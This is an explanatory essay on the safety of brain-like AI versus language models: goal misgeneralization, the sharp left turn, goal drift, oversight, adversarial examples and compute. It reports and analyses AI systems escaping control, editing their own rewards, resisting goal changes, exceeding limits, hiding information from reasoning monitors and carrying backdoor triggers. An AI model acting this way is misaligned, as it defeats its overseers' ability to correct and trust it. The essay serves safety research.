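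The best-known demonstration comes from older game-playing agents. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped and dodged skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent learned to collect keys and open chests in a world where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting more than it could use.

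Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the first mistake much rarer. This fix was easy because the researchers already knew which coincidence to remove.

Language models can generalise in stranger ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave people. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the model had apparently learned the bad intent as well as the bad code.

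The researchers also trained a version that gave such answers only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Testers who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Later that year, Anthropic reported that cheating on programming tasks had similarly spread to sabotage.

The damage may be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored normal behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But developers have to notice a fault before they can repair it. They can retest a conventional model after each round of fine-tuning, whereas a system that learns continuously might learn a narrow lesson like the one about insecure code at any time.

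The finding may not apply to brain-like AI, though. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from human text how malicious characters talk, and the fine-tuning made it talk like one. An agent that never learned by imitation would not have learned such a character.

### Why constant learning might help

Byrnes thinks people who work on language models worry too much about goal misgeneralization in brain-like AI, because they are used to training a system first and releasing it afterwards. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he points out that an agent that never stops learning gets a reward or penalty for each thing it does, and its critic changes accordingly. Once the agent has done something, that action is no longer outside its experience.

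A CoinRun agent that kept learning after the researchers moved the coin would run to the end of the level and receive no reward. If it valued the end at 1 and corrected its estimate by 10% of the error each time, the value would fall to 0.35 after ten visits and below 0.1 after 22. But this would teach it only that the end of the level was worthless, and it would not learn the coin's value until it happened to touch one.

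The argument also holds only if the AI keeps receiving a correct reward. A game program can always check whether the player has reached the coin, but an AI that runs a company would need something to score its work correctly for years.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off. Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralization to an agent's desires failing to update, and specification gaming to updates that make things worse. More learning brings the agent's desires closer to its reward function, including any loopholes in it. A language model trained on a faulty reward at least stops getting worse when training ends.

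### Mistakes that learning can't correct

Byrnes accepts that constant learning doesn't help with irreversible acts, because the penalty would come too late. An agent might, for example, copy itself to a computer outside its operators' control, edit its own reward function, or build another powerful AI.

An AI may also build a new AI that doesn't share its goals. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argues that an AI that wants more human lives will make sure its successor wants them too, but one that only dislikes committing murder itself has less reason to pass that dislike on. Similarly, someone who hates picking up insects may be happy for someone else to do it. Byrnes replies that people's sense of responsibility covers such cases. For example, someone who builds a robot to kill a friend is still a bad friend. He isn't sure how far this sense would hold up in an AI.

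The objection matters for his own plan, because the pride he hopes will restrain a brain-like AI is mostly about the AI's own conduct.

Learning also can't correct a desire if the agent deliberately avoids the experience that would change it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", and it protects good and bad goals equally. An honest AI could avoid temptation this way, but the cleaning agent that preferred forged ratings could also turn down jobs in houses where the owner inspects every room.

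Besides editing its critic, an AI could lower its own learning rate, or give itself a way to review each change to its desires and undo the ones it disliked.

An AI that keeps learning would often have a reason to resist changes to its goals. Byrnes imagines a man halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man would refuse because he wants the campaign to succeed. Byrnes expects an AI with long-term goals to resist changes to them by default, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. People, for example, often look back on changes in their desires and believe they have become wiser.

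Agents can also avoid correction without planning to. If a critic wrongly gives something a very low value, the agent will stay away from it and never learn that the value was wrong. Byrnes describes a related case in humans, where the mere thought of a spider can frighten someone with a phobia. The fear then reinforces itself, so even thousands of harmless encounters may not reduce it.

These exceptions would make up a tiny share of what an agent did in a day, but they include escaping, rewriting its own goals and avoiding correction, which people would most want to prevent because mistakes there would do the most harm. Constant learning should make a brain-like AI more reliable at ordinary work, but it offers the least protection against these acts.

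### The sharp left turn

Constant learning could also damage goals that were good to begin with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems would become very capable in areas far beyond their training, including areas that would let them reshape the world, but their alignment, the fit between their goals and what people intended, would not carry over.

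His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving many descendants, but once people could reason about such things, they invented condoms.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Animals in each generation go through billions of learning steps during their lives, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Human abilities grew rapidly when culture let people pass on what they had learned. In a later version, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he doubts that AI research has a comparable amount of untapped learning that could suddenly become available.

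Byrnes agrees that the analogy is poor and rebuilds the argument without it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he says that open-ended progress requires an agent to produce new ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available AI models couldn't do this to any significant degree, mainly because they couldn't build lastingly on what they had worked out.

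An agent that keeps making discoveries changes its own circumstances, because each discovery gives it new options and new ways of thinking about the old ones. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a designer called Ev, who creates human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them drives such as a dislike of pain, a taste for sweet food and a wish to explore. She tests them in Africa, and the design works. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using contraceptives, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Although Ev chose every drive, she couldn't have predicted what people would come to want. Byrnes expects AI programmers to be surprised in the same way.

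Other writers think Ev should be fairly satisfied, because people haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the galaxy. Byrnes answers that Ev's feelings depend on story details that anyone can make up, but that she would be surprised in any case. The story is therefore good evidence that open-ended learners are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that they become dangerous.

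The story also covers thousands of generations, each of which started learning from scratch in a new culture. A single AI that learned fast enough might go through as much change in a few years, but we can't tell from human history how much one mind's goals would shift during that change.

Byrnes supports testing AI systems before release but doesn't expect tests to give people much confidence in a system that keeps learning. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he is "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in future. An AI chief executive would have to keep mastering subjects that nobody could list in advance. *Bounded Alignment* similarly argues that when an agent learns throughout its life, any "factory settings" for good behaviour could fade as it learns more, or the agent could decide to remove them.

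Millidge and Pope are more hopeful. They argue that alignment should carry over to new situations more easily than ability does, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes illustrates this by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could apply them to inventions that didn't exist yet, and ask when unsure. Ev gave her humans only a few crude drives, but a commenter adds that language models have learned from court rulings, works of philosophy and millions of anecdotes in which people say how they felt.

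The commenter's point favours language models, which start with a detailed picture of human preferences. Byrnes doubts that even an AI with such a picture would stay motivated to act on it as its ideas and options kept changing. The same commenter expects abilities to grow slowly enough for developers to correct each new generation of models. Byrnes answers that humans went from making stone tools 100,000 years ago to building nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains.

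Keeping people involved at every step would help, since they could comment on each discovery before the AI acted on it. Byrnes notes that most people used AI this way when he wrote, but he expects developers to move to systems that work alone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent days on an intrusion, which shows that developers were already letting some systems work for long periods without anyone stepping in.

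### When the meaning of a goal changes

If further learning might spoil an AI's goals, developers could try to freeze them. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want, just as reading about a drug differs from taking it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that a brain-like AI needs to learn about the world to get anything important done, but that developers might be able to stop or limit changes to what it wants once its goals are good.

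The first kind of learning keeps changing the concepts that goals refer to, which is also a problem for LeCun's frozen cost. Suppose developers find the AI's concept of "human flourishing" and give it a permanently high value. Later the AI has the chance to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Some of what it associates with flourishing supports doing this, and some doesn't. A person in that position would think it over, and her social instincts would keep producing reactions until she reached a view.

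Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do. It might settle on a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with new ones that had no value attached, and stop caring. He warns that people easily underestimate the problem because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good". People use their whole moral sense to judge whether something counts as flourishing, while an AI without human-like drives would have only the concept.

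A commenter on the essay thinks that an AI might manage better than this. Claude already reasons in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. The commenter also argues that people owe much of their morality to culture. Almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, even though many saw slaves suffer every day, so innate sympathy wasn't enough. Byrnes's essay had already partly answered the point about Claude. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be truly new to a language model in the way that today's world would have been to an ancient Egyptian.

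In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two dilemmas he has struggled with, one about the AI's gut reactions and the other about its values. The AI learns its gut reactions, such as whether an act feels honest, from some signal that labels acts as good or bad.

| What might change | If developers let it keep changing | If developers fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Gut reactions | New technology eventually leads to cases where the labels no longer match what the developers meant | The AI's concepts move on, and its old reactions no longer mean what they used to |
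| Values, such as "torture is bad" | Nobody can work out what the AI will want later | The AI can't grow morally, and its values may break down in a very different world |

He kept switching between plans, rejecting one because of the middle column and the next because of the last column. He now leans towards letting both gut reactions and values keep changing, since people already live that way, and he hopes the AI would use its foresight to protect the values most important to it. He would also prefer an AI that discussed its ideas with people to one that carried them out. This would postpone some of the changes, but not all, since hard thinking about philosophy can overturn a mind's concepts without any new technology.

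One possible compromise comes from his hypothetical circuit for social drives. He thinks the part that learns to recognise other people updates only when someone is physically present. At other times it still responds to the thought of a person but doesn't learn. As a result, someone who gets away with cheating an absent friend doesn't learn to stop caring about absent friends. Engineers could copy this by choosing the conditions under which each reaction can change.

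Byrnes also mentions an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers give an AI social and moral drives they are happy with, then accept whatever it comes to want after learning and reflection. Parents do roughly this with their children, but they know that their children have human drives, and no generation has ever taken over from the last one all at once.

### Supervisors that fall behind

If a system's goals may change while it works, somebody has to keep checking them. Many researchers hope to do this with amplified oversight, in which weaker but trusted AIs help people supervise stronger ones. The supervisor might need more time than the stronger AI to judge each decision, but would have to check only a small sample of them.

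Byrnes doubts that spot checks by a weaker AI would work for an agent that keeps learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. A weaker AI checks 0.1% of its decisions, which would be 20 if the agent has made 20,000. One might be to drop a supplier, for reasons that depend on months of negotiations, failed experiments and knowledge of the staff. To judge that decision, the supervisor would have to learn most of what the agent had learned, so checking 20 decisions could take nearly as much work as repeating the whole project.

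A supervisor that did keep up would have to take in the same new ideas and options that might have changed the stronger AI's motives, and these could change the supervisor's motives too.

Greenblatt, who expects current methods of control to carry over, argues in the comments that developers will have a less capable system of the new kind before they have a fully capable one. They could then practise on agents that had spent a week on a small project before they trusted one with a company.

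In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith wants people to judge the decisions of AI systems and also control the systems' motivations and options well enough to use their labour safely. Limits on an agent's options would help with the company, because a supervisor who can't tell whether dropping the supplier is wise can still block a payment to an unapproved account. Human auditors similarly look for theft and false records without learning to run the business.

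The supervisor could also follow the project from the first day, so that it never had six months of work to catch up on. To keep its motives from drifting, developers could regularly replace it with a saved copy of the original. But each new copy would need a briefing, and the agent it supervises would probably have written much of the briefing material.

Byrnes's example is convincing about judging whether a strategy is good, but less so about catching an agent that breaks a clear rule, unless the agent can spread the violation over many steps that each look innocent. Researchers could test this now by giving a language-model agent a long project that includes a hidden act of sabotage, then comparing how often supervisors who followed the work and supervisors who saw only samples catch it.

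### Language models that remember

Language models are becoming less fixed. Developers give them notes that persist between tasks, and researchers have built models that train on their own output. Even without lasting memory, a model can drift from its goal during a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job, then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may keep to their goals for longer.

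Lasting memory can have a larger effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) examines agents that improve themselves with use. One coding agent refused nearly every harmful request at first, but only a little over half after it built up a memory of its earlier work. The paper also describes a customer service agent that could learn from its records that refunds earn high ratings, and start offering them to people who hadn't asked. Models that trained on tasks they generated themselves also tended to become less safe.

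*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when models are rewarded for breaking rules. Models that initially followed the rules shifted quickly towards breaking them as they experienced the rewards. In groups of agents, successful violations spread from one agent to another, and earlier safety training gave only limited protection.

In all these cases, the agents drifted towards whatever the situation or the reward encouraged. This supports the worry about learning from a faulty reward. It is much weaker evidence for the sharp left turn, because none of the agents drifted after discovering a new way of understanding the world. The experiments were short and often artificial, and none tested an agent over months of real work.

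Models with memory therefore share some of the instability that Byrnes expects from brain-like AI, but their operators can undo the changes more easily. Notes are text, so a person can read them, and deleting them returns the model to exactly the version that the developers tested. If the model's weights have changed, the operators need a saved copy of the old weights to restore that version.

Operators of a brain-like AI could save copies too, since it would be software. But suppose they found after six months that the agent running their company had begun to deceive them. They would have to work out when the change started, and restoring a copy from before then would erase everything the agent had learned about the business since.

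## Predicting and inspecting the system

Operators would have to look inside the agent running their company, or understand it well enough to predict the change, to learn when it began to deceive them. Brain-like AI might be easier to predict and inspect, because people have a lot of practice predicting one another and neuroscientists have spent decades working out what brain cells do.

### Eight ways to learn safety from the brain

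*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out this case at length and reviews eight proposals. It points out that people cope with very unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely, and work out what someone means by an ambiguous request. A machine that did these things in the same way would be a familiar kind of intelligence, so its mistakes should be easier to foresee.

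| Proposal | What researchers would do | What they hope to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Train networks to predict neurons' responses, then find out what makes those responses reliable | AI that copes with strange inputs |
| Embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, and give it a virtual body | A simulated mind with human safeguards |
| Detailed simulation | Rebuild a brain from its measured wiring and activity | The same |
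| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing models of how people reason under uncertainty | A simulated mind that people can check |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Make a network's internal activity more like a person's | AI that understands what people mean and copes with strange inputs |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Put AI through challenges like those that shaped animals | Built-in limits on behaviour |
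| Inferring the brain's goals | Work out which losses and rewards the brain learns from | Better reward functions |
| Neuroscience methods for AI | Study networks with the tools used on brains | AI that people can check |

Byrnes's search for the drives behind kindness belongs with inferring the brain's goals.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals exist only in white papers, blog posts and short talks. They also say that detailed brain simulation is probably many years away and would waste a lot of computing power. Copying only the brain's goals or algorithms would take less computing, but it might leave out the details that make brains reliable, and nobody can say in advance which details those are.

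They also ask whether humans are safe, since people fight wars and favour their own group. They would therefore copy only selected strengths, such as reliable perception and cooperation. This is sensible if researchers can measure a strength and separate it from the rest of the brain. Perception is the easiest strength to test this on, because an experimenter can show the same picture to a person, a monkey and a machine.

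### Pictures that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an AI system fail. In the roadmap's example, a change too small for people to see makes a network confidently label a picture of a chihuahua as a microwave. To find such a change, an attacker can use the same calculation that trains the network, but use it to increase the error by adjusting the picture instead of the weights.

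Researchers often measure the size of a change to a picture by squaring the change to each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size about 1.73. A standard picture for these networks has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size 3 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 2 levels out of 255.

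The most successful defence is adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimise

average over pictures of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ) ], with the size of δ at most ε

Here x is a picture, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed. In practice, the training program applies the attack to each picture and then trains the network to give the right answer for the altered version.

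The defence is only partly effective. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a strong example of a defended model that identifies 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. Language models and superhuman Go programs have similar weaknesses. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks for classifying small pictures took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

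### Training networks on brain data

The changes that fool networks hardly affect people, so several groups have tried to make networks more robust by making them more like brains. The roadmap collects the results.

| Neurons recorded | How the researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in mouse visual cortex | The network had to find the same pictures similar as the neurons did | Random noise | 22.5% |
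| 188 in a late stage of monkey vision | The network's activity had to resemble the neurons' | Deliberate attack | 20.9% |
| 102 in an early stage of monkey vision | A fixed first stage imitated the neurons | Strong deliberate attack | 37.1% |
| 458 in an early stage of monkey vision | The network also had to predict the neurons' responses | Distorted pictures | 9.0% |

These gains are measured against networks with no defence. Mineault and colleagues complain that most of the papers don't compare their method with adversarial training, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

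The largest gain may also be overestimated. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) could not run the standard set of attacks on networks with the imitation first stage, because that stage alters or hides the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change the picture. A network can then pass a test because the attack failed to find its weak points.

Copying the randomness of real neurons may help too. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that random variation in a network's responses made it harder to fool with altered pictures and sounds, but less accurate on unaltered ones.

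To estimate the most that brain data could achieve, Mineault and colleagues replaced the brain with a small network that was already robust. They then trained a second network, the student, to imitate this teacher. With the least training data, the student classified 45% of attacked examples correctly when it learned only from labels, and 62% when it also had to match the teacher's internal activity. Adversarial training alone reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a similar experiment with photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity. Recordings from real brains are also noisy.

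They conclude that using brain data directly is only a limited way to make networks more robust. They still hope that understanding how the brain achieves robustness will inspire better methods, which assumes that the brain's method is better than existing ones.

### Attacking a monkey's neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, neural representations, tested that assumption on the brain itself. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Nobody can calculate an attack on a brain directly, so they built a stand-in and improved it over six days:

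1. They fitted a robust artificial network to predict how each site would respond to a picture.
2. They used this model to find the small change that should affect each site most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the results and made better attacks for the next day.

They defined a site's sensitivity as

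average over pictures of [ largest change in response ÷ the site's normal variation ]

If a site's firing normally varies by 40 spikes a second and the worst alteration shifts it by 20, its sensitivity to that picture is 0.5. Dividing by the normal variation lets researchers compare neurons with the units of an artificial network.

The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary network, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The comparison favoured the monkey because the researchers attacked the artificial networks knowing all their weights, but attacked the brain through an imperfect model, so better attacks on the brain could only make its neurons look more sensitive.

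Pictures from the category that excited a site least normally produced little response. After a change of size 10, they produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for pictures from the category that excited it most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like anything in that second category. The neurons responded even to changes of size 1, where people asked whether a picture had changed were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

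The study is small and looks at single sites, whereas animals act on the combined activity of many neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that a later stage may correct the errors, or that primate vision is less robust than is commonly thought.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

Experiments on people give some support to the second explanation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw altered pictures for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network barely affected their answers. But when the researchers used a robust network to design changes of size 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes were aimed at a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11%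 by chance.

A change of size 30, spread evenly, alters each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is not tiny. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work showing that, above a size of about 20, people can be fooled simply by pasting in another object. Pasting doesn't fully explain the result here, because blending in other pictures to the same extent had no effect. But someone who calls an altered picture of a dog a cat may be correctly reporting that it now contains cat-like features. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly found that pictures which fool the best networks often fool people, and concluded that making networks more human-like won't solve the problem.

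Most of the evidence suggests that robust networks don't see the world the way people do, even if some of the same pictures can fool both. If they did see it the same way, their mistakes would be easy to foresee. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with monkey visual cortex and found them no more similar to it than ordinary networks, although some earlier studies had found that they were.

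Reznik and colleagues tested the idea on people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, for example with one network calling a picture a lion and the other calling it a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

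The networks' scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear, because when two networks give opposite answers, each person agrees with exactly one of them and the average has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not involved in making the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately odd, but operators most need to know what a system will do in odd cases.

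So a network can resist attacks about as well as a monkey's neurons and still make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. Brain-like AI might make fewer of these mistakes if engineers copied how people categorise things as well as how stable their responses are, but none of these experiments copied both.

### Predicting mistakes and predicting motives

Most fears about brain-like AI have little to do with perception. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not mistake its systems for something else. Knowing what a system might misperceive doesn't help predict that kind of behavior, just as knowing that a colleague might misread a blurred sign doesn't help predict whether he would take a bribe.

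Perception matters when an agent's rewards depend on it. Byrnes would give an AI detectors for human faces and voices, so that its sympathy applied to people. An agent looking for the most rewarding situation would in effect be searching for an adversarial example, a pattern that triggered the detector more strongly than any real face. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a faithful copy of the brain's detectors would have this weakness too. People are partly protected because nobody can read the connection strengths in their brains and calculate which image would trigger their detectors most strongly, but an AI might be able to read its own weights.

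Motives are harder to forecast from a design. Developers of a brain-like AI would know its reward function exactly, but its critic would depend on everything that had happened to it. Mineault and colleagues note, in discussing copies of whole brains, that even identical twins can lead very different lives. Analogies with people are also useful only to the extent that the machine shares human drives, which engineers may leave out.

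Developers could learn little from pre-release tests about what a brain-like agent would want after a year of work. To know its motives at that point, they would have to inspect its internal workings.

### A planner simple enough to read

A brain-like AI would have separate parts for predicting the world, estimating value and giving rewards, so an inspector would know where to look for each. One small planner is an example of how this can help.

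Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, base their model on the maps that rats and people seem to use for finding their way. Each situation is a point on a learned map, and each action is an arrow on it. One matrix, V, predicts where an action leads:

next point = current point + V × action

A second matrix, W, works backwards from a desired movement to the actions that would produce it:

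action scores = W × (goal − current point) + random noise

Suppose the map has two dimensions, the planner is at (0, 0), and the goal is at (3, 4). The planner can move one step right, up or left. In a simple version where W scores each action by how far it points towards the goal, the scores are 3, 4 and −3, so without noise the planner goes up. It then predicts its new position, (0, 1), and repeats the calculation from there until it reaches the goal. If the operators move the goal, the next scores change without any new training.

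The real maps have about 1,000 dimensions, but the method is the same. After learning to take apart shapes made of five blocks, the model could take apart shapes made of eight, which it had never seen. It also planned routes through a part of a room it had never visited.

Lin and colleagues call the model transparent, and an inspector can indeed see the goal, the predicted result of each action and the reason for each choice. But their experiments measure how well it plans and don't test how well people can understand it. The planner may need more noise to escape a trap such as a U-shaped wall, and the added noise can make it less stable.

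More importantly for safety, the planner doesn't learn its goal. People give it one as a point on the map, so there is no critic that might favor outcomes they didn't expect. But a system that ran a company would need a map with regions for things like trust and fraud, and nobody would have labelled those regions in advance. Knowing where the goal is stored doesn't help much if no one can tell what the numbers there mean.

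### Byrnes's objections to relying on inspection

In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes supports research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained system) but gives four reasons not to depend on it for brain-like AI.

Some of what the system learns may be impossible to put into words. A charismatic salesperson, for example, may rely on thousands of habits that she couldn't describe. Inspecting a brain-like system may also be difficult. Mineault and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that researchers still didn't know what 85% of the primary visual cortex was doing, even though it is one of the best-studied parts of the brain.

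Even labels that seem clear can mislead. Neuroscientists have long described cells by the pictures that excite them, but Guo and colleagues could make a cell respond more strongly to the pictures that normally excite it least than to those that normally excite it most. An inspector who labelled a unit "face" using ordinary photographs might be wrong about how it would behave in unusual cases.

Byrnes's next objection is the number of entries. If a person needed ten minutes to understand each one, a million entries would take about 83 years of full-time work. Other AI systems could do most of the labelling, but the operators would then have to trust those systems. Inspectors could also focus on the entries that the critic rates very highly or very badly, since these influence the agent's behaviour most.

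The system would also keep changing. Byrnes asks whether its operators would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and adds that a less careful competitor could let its own AI run at full speed. The operators may not need to pause the system, since they could study a copy while the original kept running. But if the analysis took a week, the results would describe the system as it was a week earlier. That delay might be short enough to catch a gradual drift in its goals, but not a sudden decision to escape.

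Some people reply that a brain-like AI would still be easier to understand than a language model. Byrnes calls this a red herring, because his four problems would remain even if it were true. He is right that being easier to understand than a language model wouldn't make a system safe, but the comparison still matters for choosing between the two. Some of his problems also apply to language models, which have vast numbers of entries, many of them hard to describe, and whose developers face competition. But a language model's weights don't change between releases, so a label that took months to work out remains valid until the next version.

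### Reasoning in readable text

Researchers have had more practice inspecting language models, because these already exist. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether it affects what the model writes. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern linked to malicious characters that helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one area makes it behave badly in others. Even if these methods worked on a brain-like AI's world-model, they would have to keep up with its learning.

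Language models also do part of their reasoning in words, writing out intermediate steps on a hard task and reading them as they continue. Since a model's weights don't change as it works, a long plan usually has to pass through this text, where a person or another AI can read it. A brain-like AI could keep a plan in its internal activity and changing weights without putting it into words.

Reading a model's reasoning has already been useful. The UK's AI Security Institute could tell from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds before taking it. Testers couldn't have told from its actions alone whether it had ignored a limit or failed to notice it.

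But the text is an incomplete record, because the model doesn't write down much of the calculation behind each word. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of its writing, and a monitor that read every word almost never flagged a problem. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so developers can't assume this advantage will last.

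A more brain-like system could keep some of the advantage if its parts communicated in words, as in Millidge's picture of a controller that prompts a language model. An inspector could then read the instructions the parts send each other. But if developers rewarded the whole system only for results, it would learn whatever wording worked best, and that wording might gradually stop meaning what a human reader would think it meant.

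## Compute, speed of arrival and the number of builders

Inspectors can study a system only if they know it exists and have time to examine it. Both depend partly on how much computing power the system needs. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest language models. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need so little computing power that thousands of groups could train one.

### Why a cheaper AI is more dangerous

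If two AIs had equally risky goals, but one cost a billion dollars to train and the other cost $10,000, many more people could build the cheaper one, including careless people. It would also have more places to hide if it escaped, because it could run on almost any rented or stolen chips.

If each of n builders has an independent chance p of letting a dangerous system loose, the chance that at least one of them does so is

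1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five builders each have a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. With 10,000 builders, each a hundred times less likely to make one, it is about 63%. Real builders copy one another's methods, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent and the 63% would probably be lower. Even so, it would be hard for each builder to be careful enough to offset such a large increase in their number.

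Efficiency also weakens the common argument that an AI wouldn't kill everyone because it would need people to run power stations and chip factories. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects that when the first human-level AI appears, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. He thinks they could learn to manage without people after very little preparation.

Cheap systems would help safety researchers too, since a university could experiment on a real one without a company's permission.

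### From one brain to thousands of builders

"Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden jump from unimpressive to superintelligent. Byrnes's argument for it has several steps, some with much stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A general learner that runs on very little power exists | Evidence: the human brain |
| Its core is simple enough to discover and program | Guess, with some support from biology |
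| It could train on about one gaming graphics card | Estimate, based on disputed views of what the brain computes |
| Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research | Guess |
| Tens of thousands of groups could then build it | Estimate, if the graphics-card figure is right |
| Tests and regulation would come too late | Guess that depends on the steps above |

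Byrnes argues for the second step from the small size of the genome, how much people have invented without a new brain design, and the uniformity of the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million similar units. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack.

He expects training a brain-like AI to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022, though he calls this a guess and doesn't defend it in the essay. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so by his estimate a brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10²².

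Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years is his most unusual claim. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast by another group, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go, and wouldn't surpass language models at anything until nearly all its parts were in place. He thinks developers could then quickly make it superhuman by adding neurons, speeding it up and running many copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the answer.

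He therefore allows zero to two years for AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, with each training run lasting perhaps a couple of weeks. At the low end, a single run could go from one to the other in the same week. AIs that improve themselves could speed this up, but his argument doesn't depend on them. In 2025 he thought all this was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Four of these steps are uncertain even if the earlier ones hold: the simple core, the graphics card, the person-years and the failure of regulation. The full scenario has a 24% chance if each of the four has a 70% chance, and a 6% chance if each has 50%. A weaker version would still matter. For example, if training took a hundred graphics cards instead of one, thousands of groups could still afford it.

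### The price of one lifetime of learning

The amount of computation in a human lifetime gives a rough check on the graphics-card estimate:

operations in a lifetime = operations per second × seconds of learning

A commenter on the essay estimates the total at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this implies that the brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The commenter estimates that this much computation costs about $200,000 and expects it to cost about $30,000 five years later, a fall of roughly 32% a year. The comment is undated, but if the price is from mid-2025, when the essay came out, the same trend gives about $140,000 for mid-2026.

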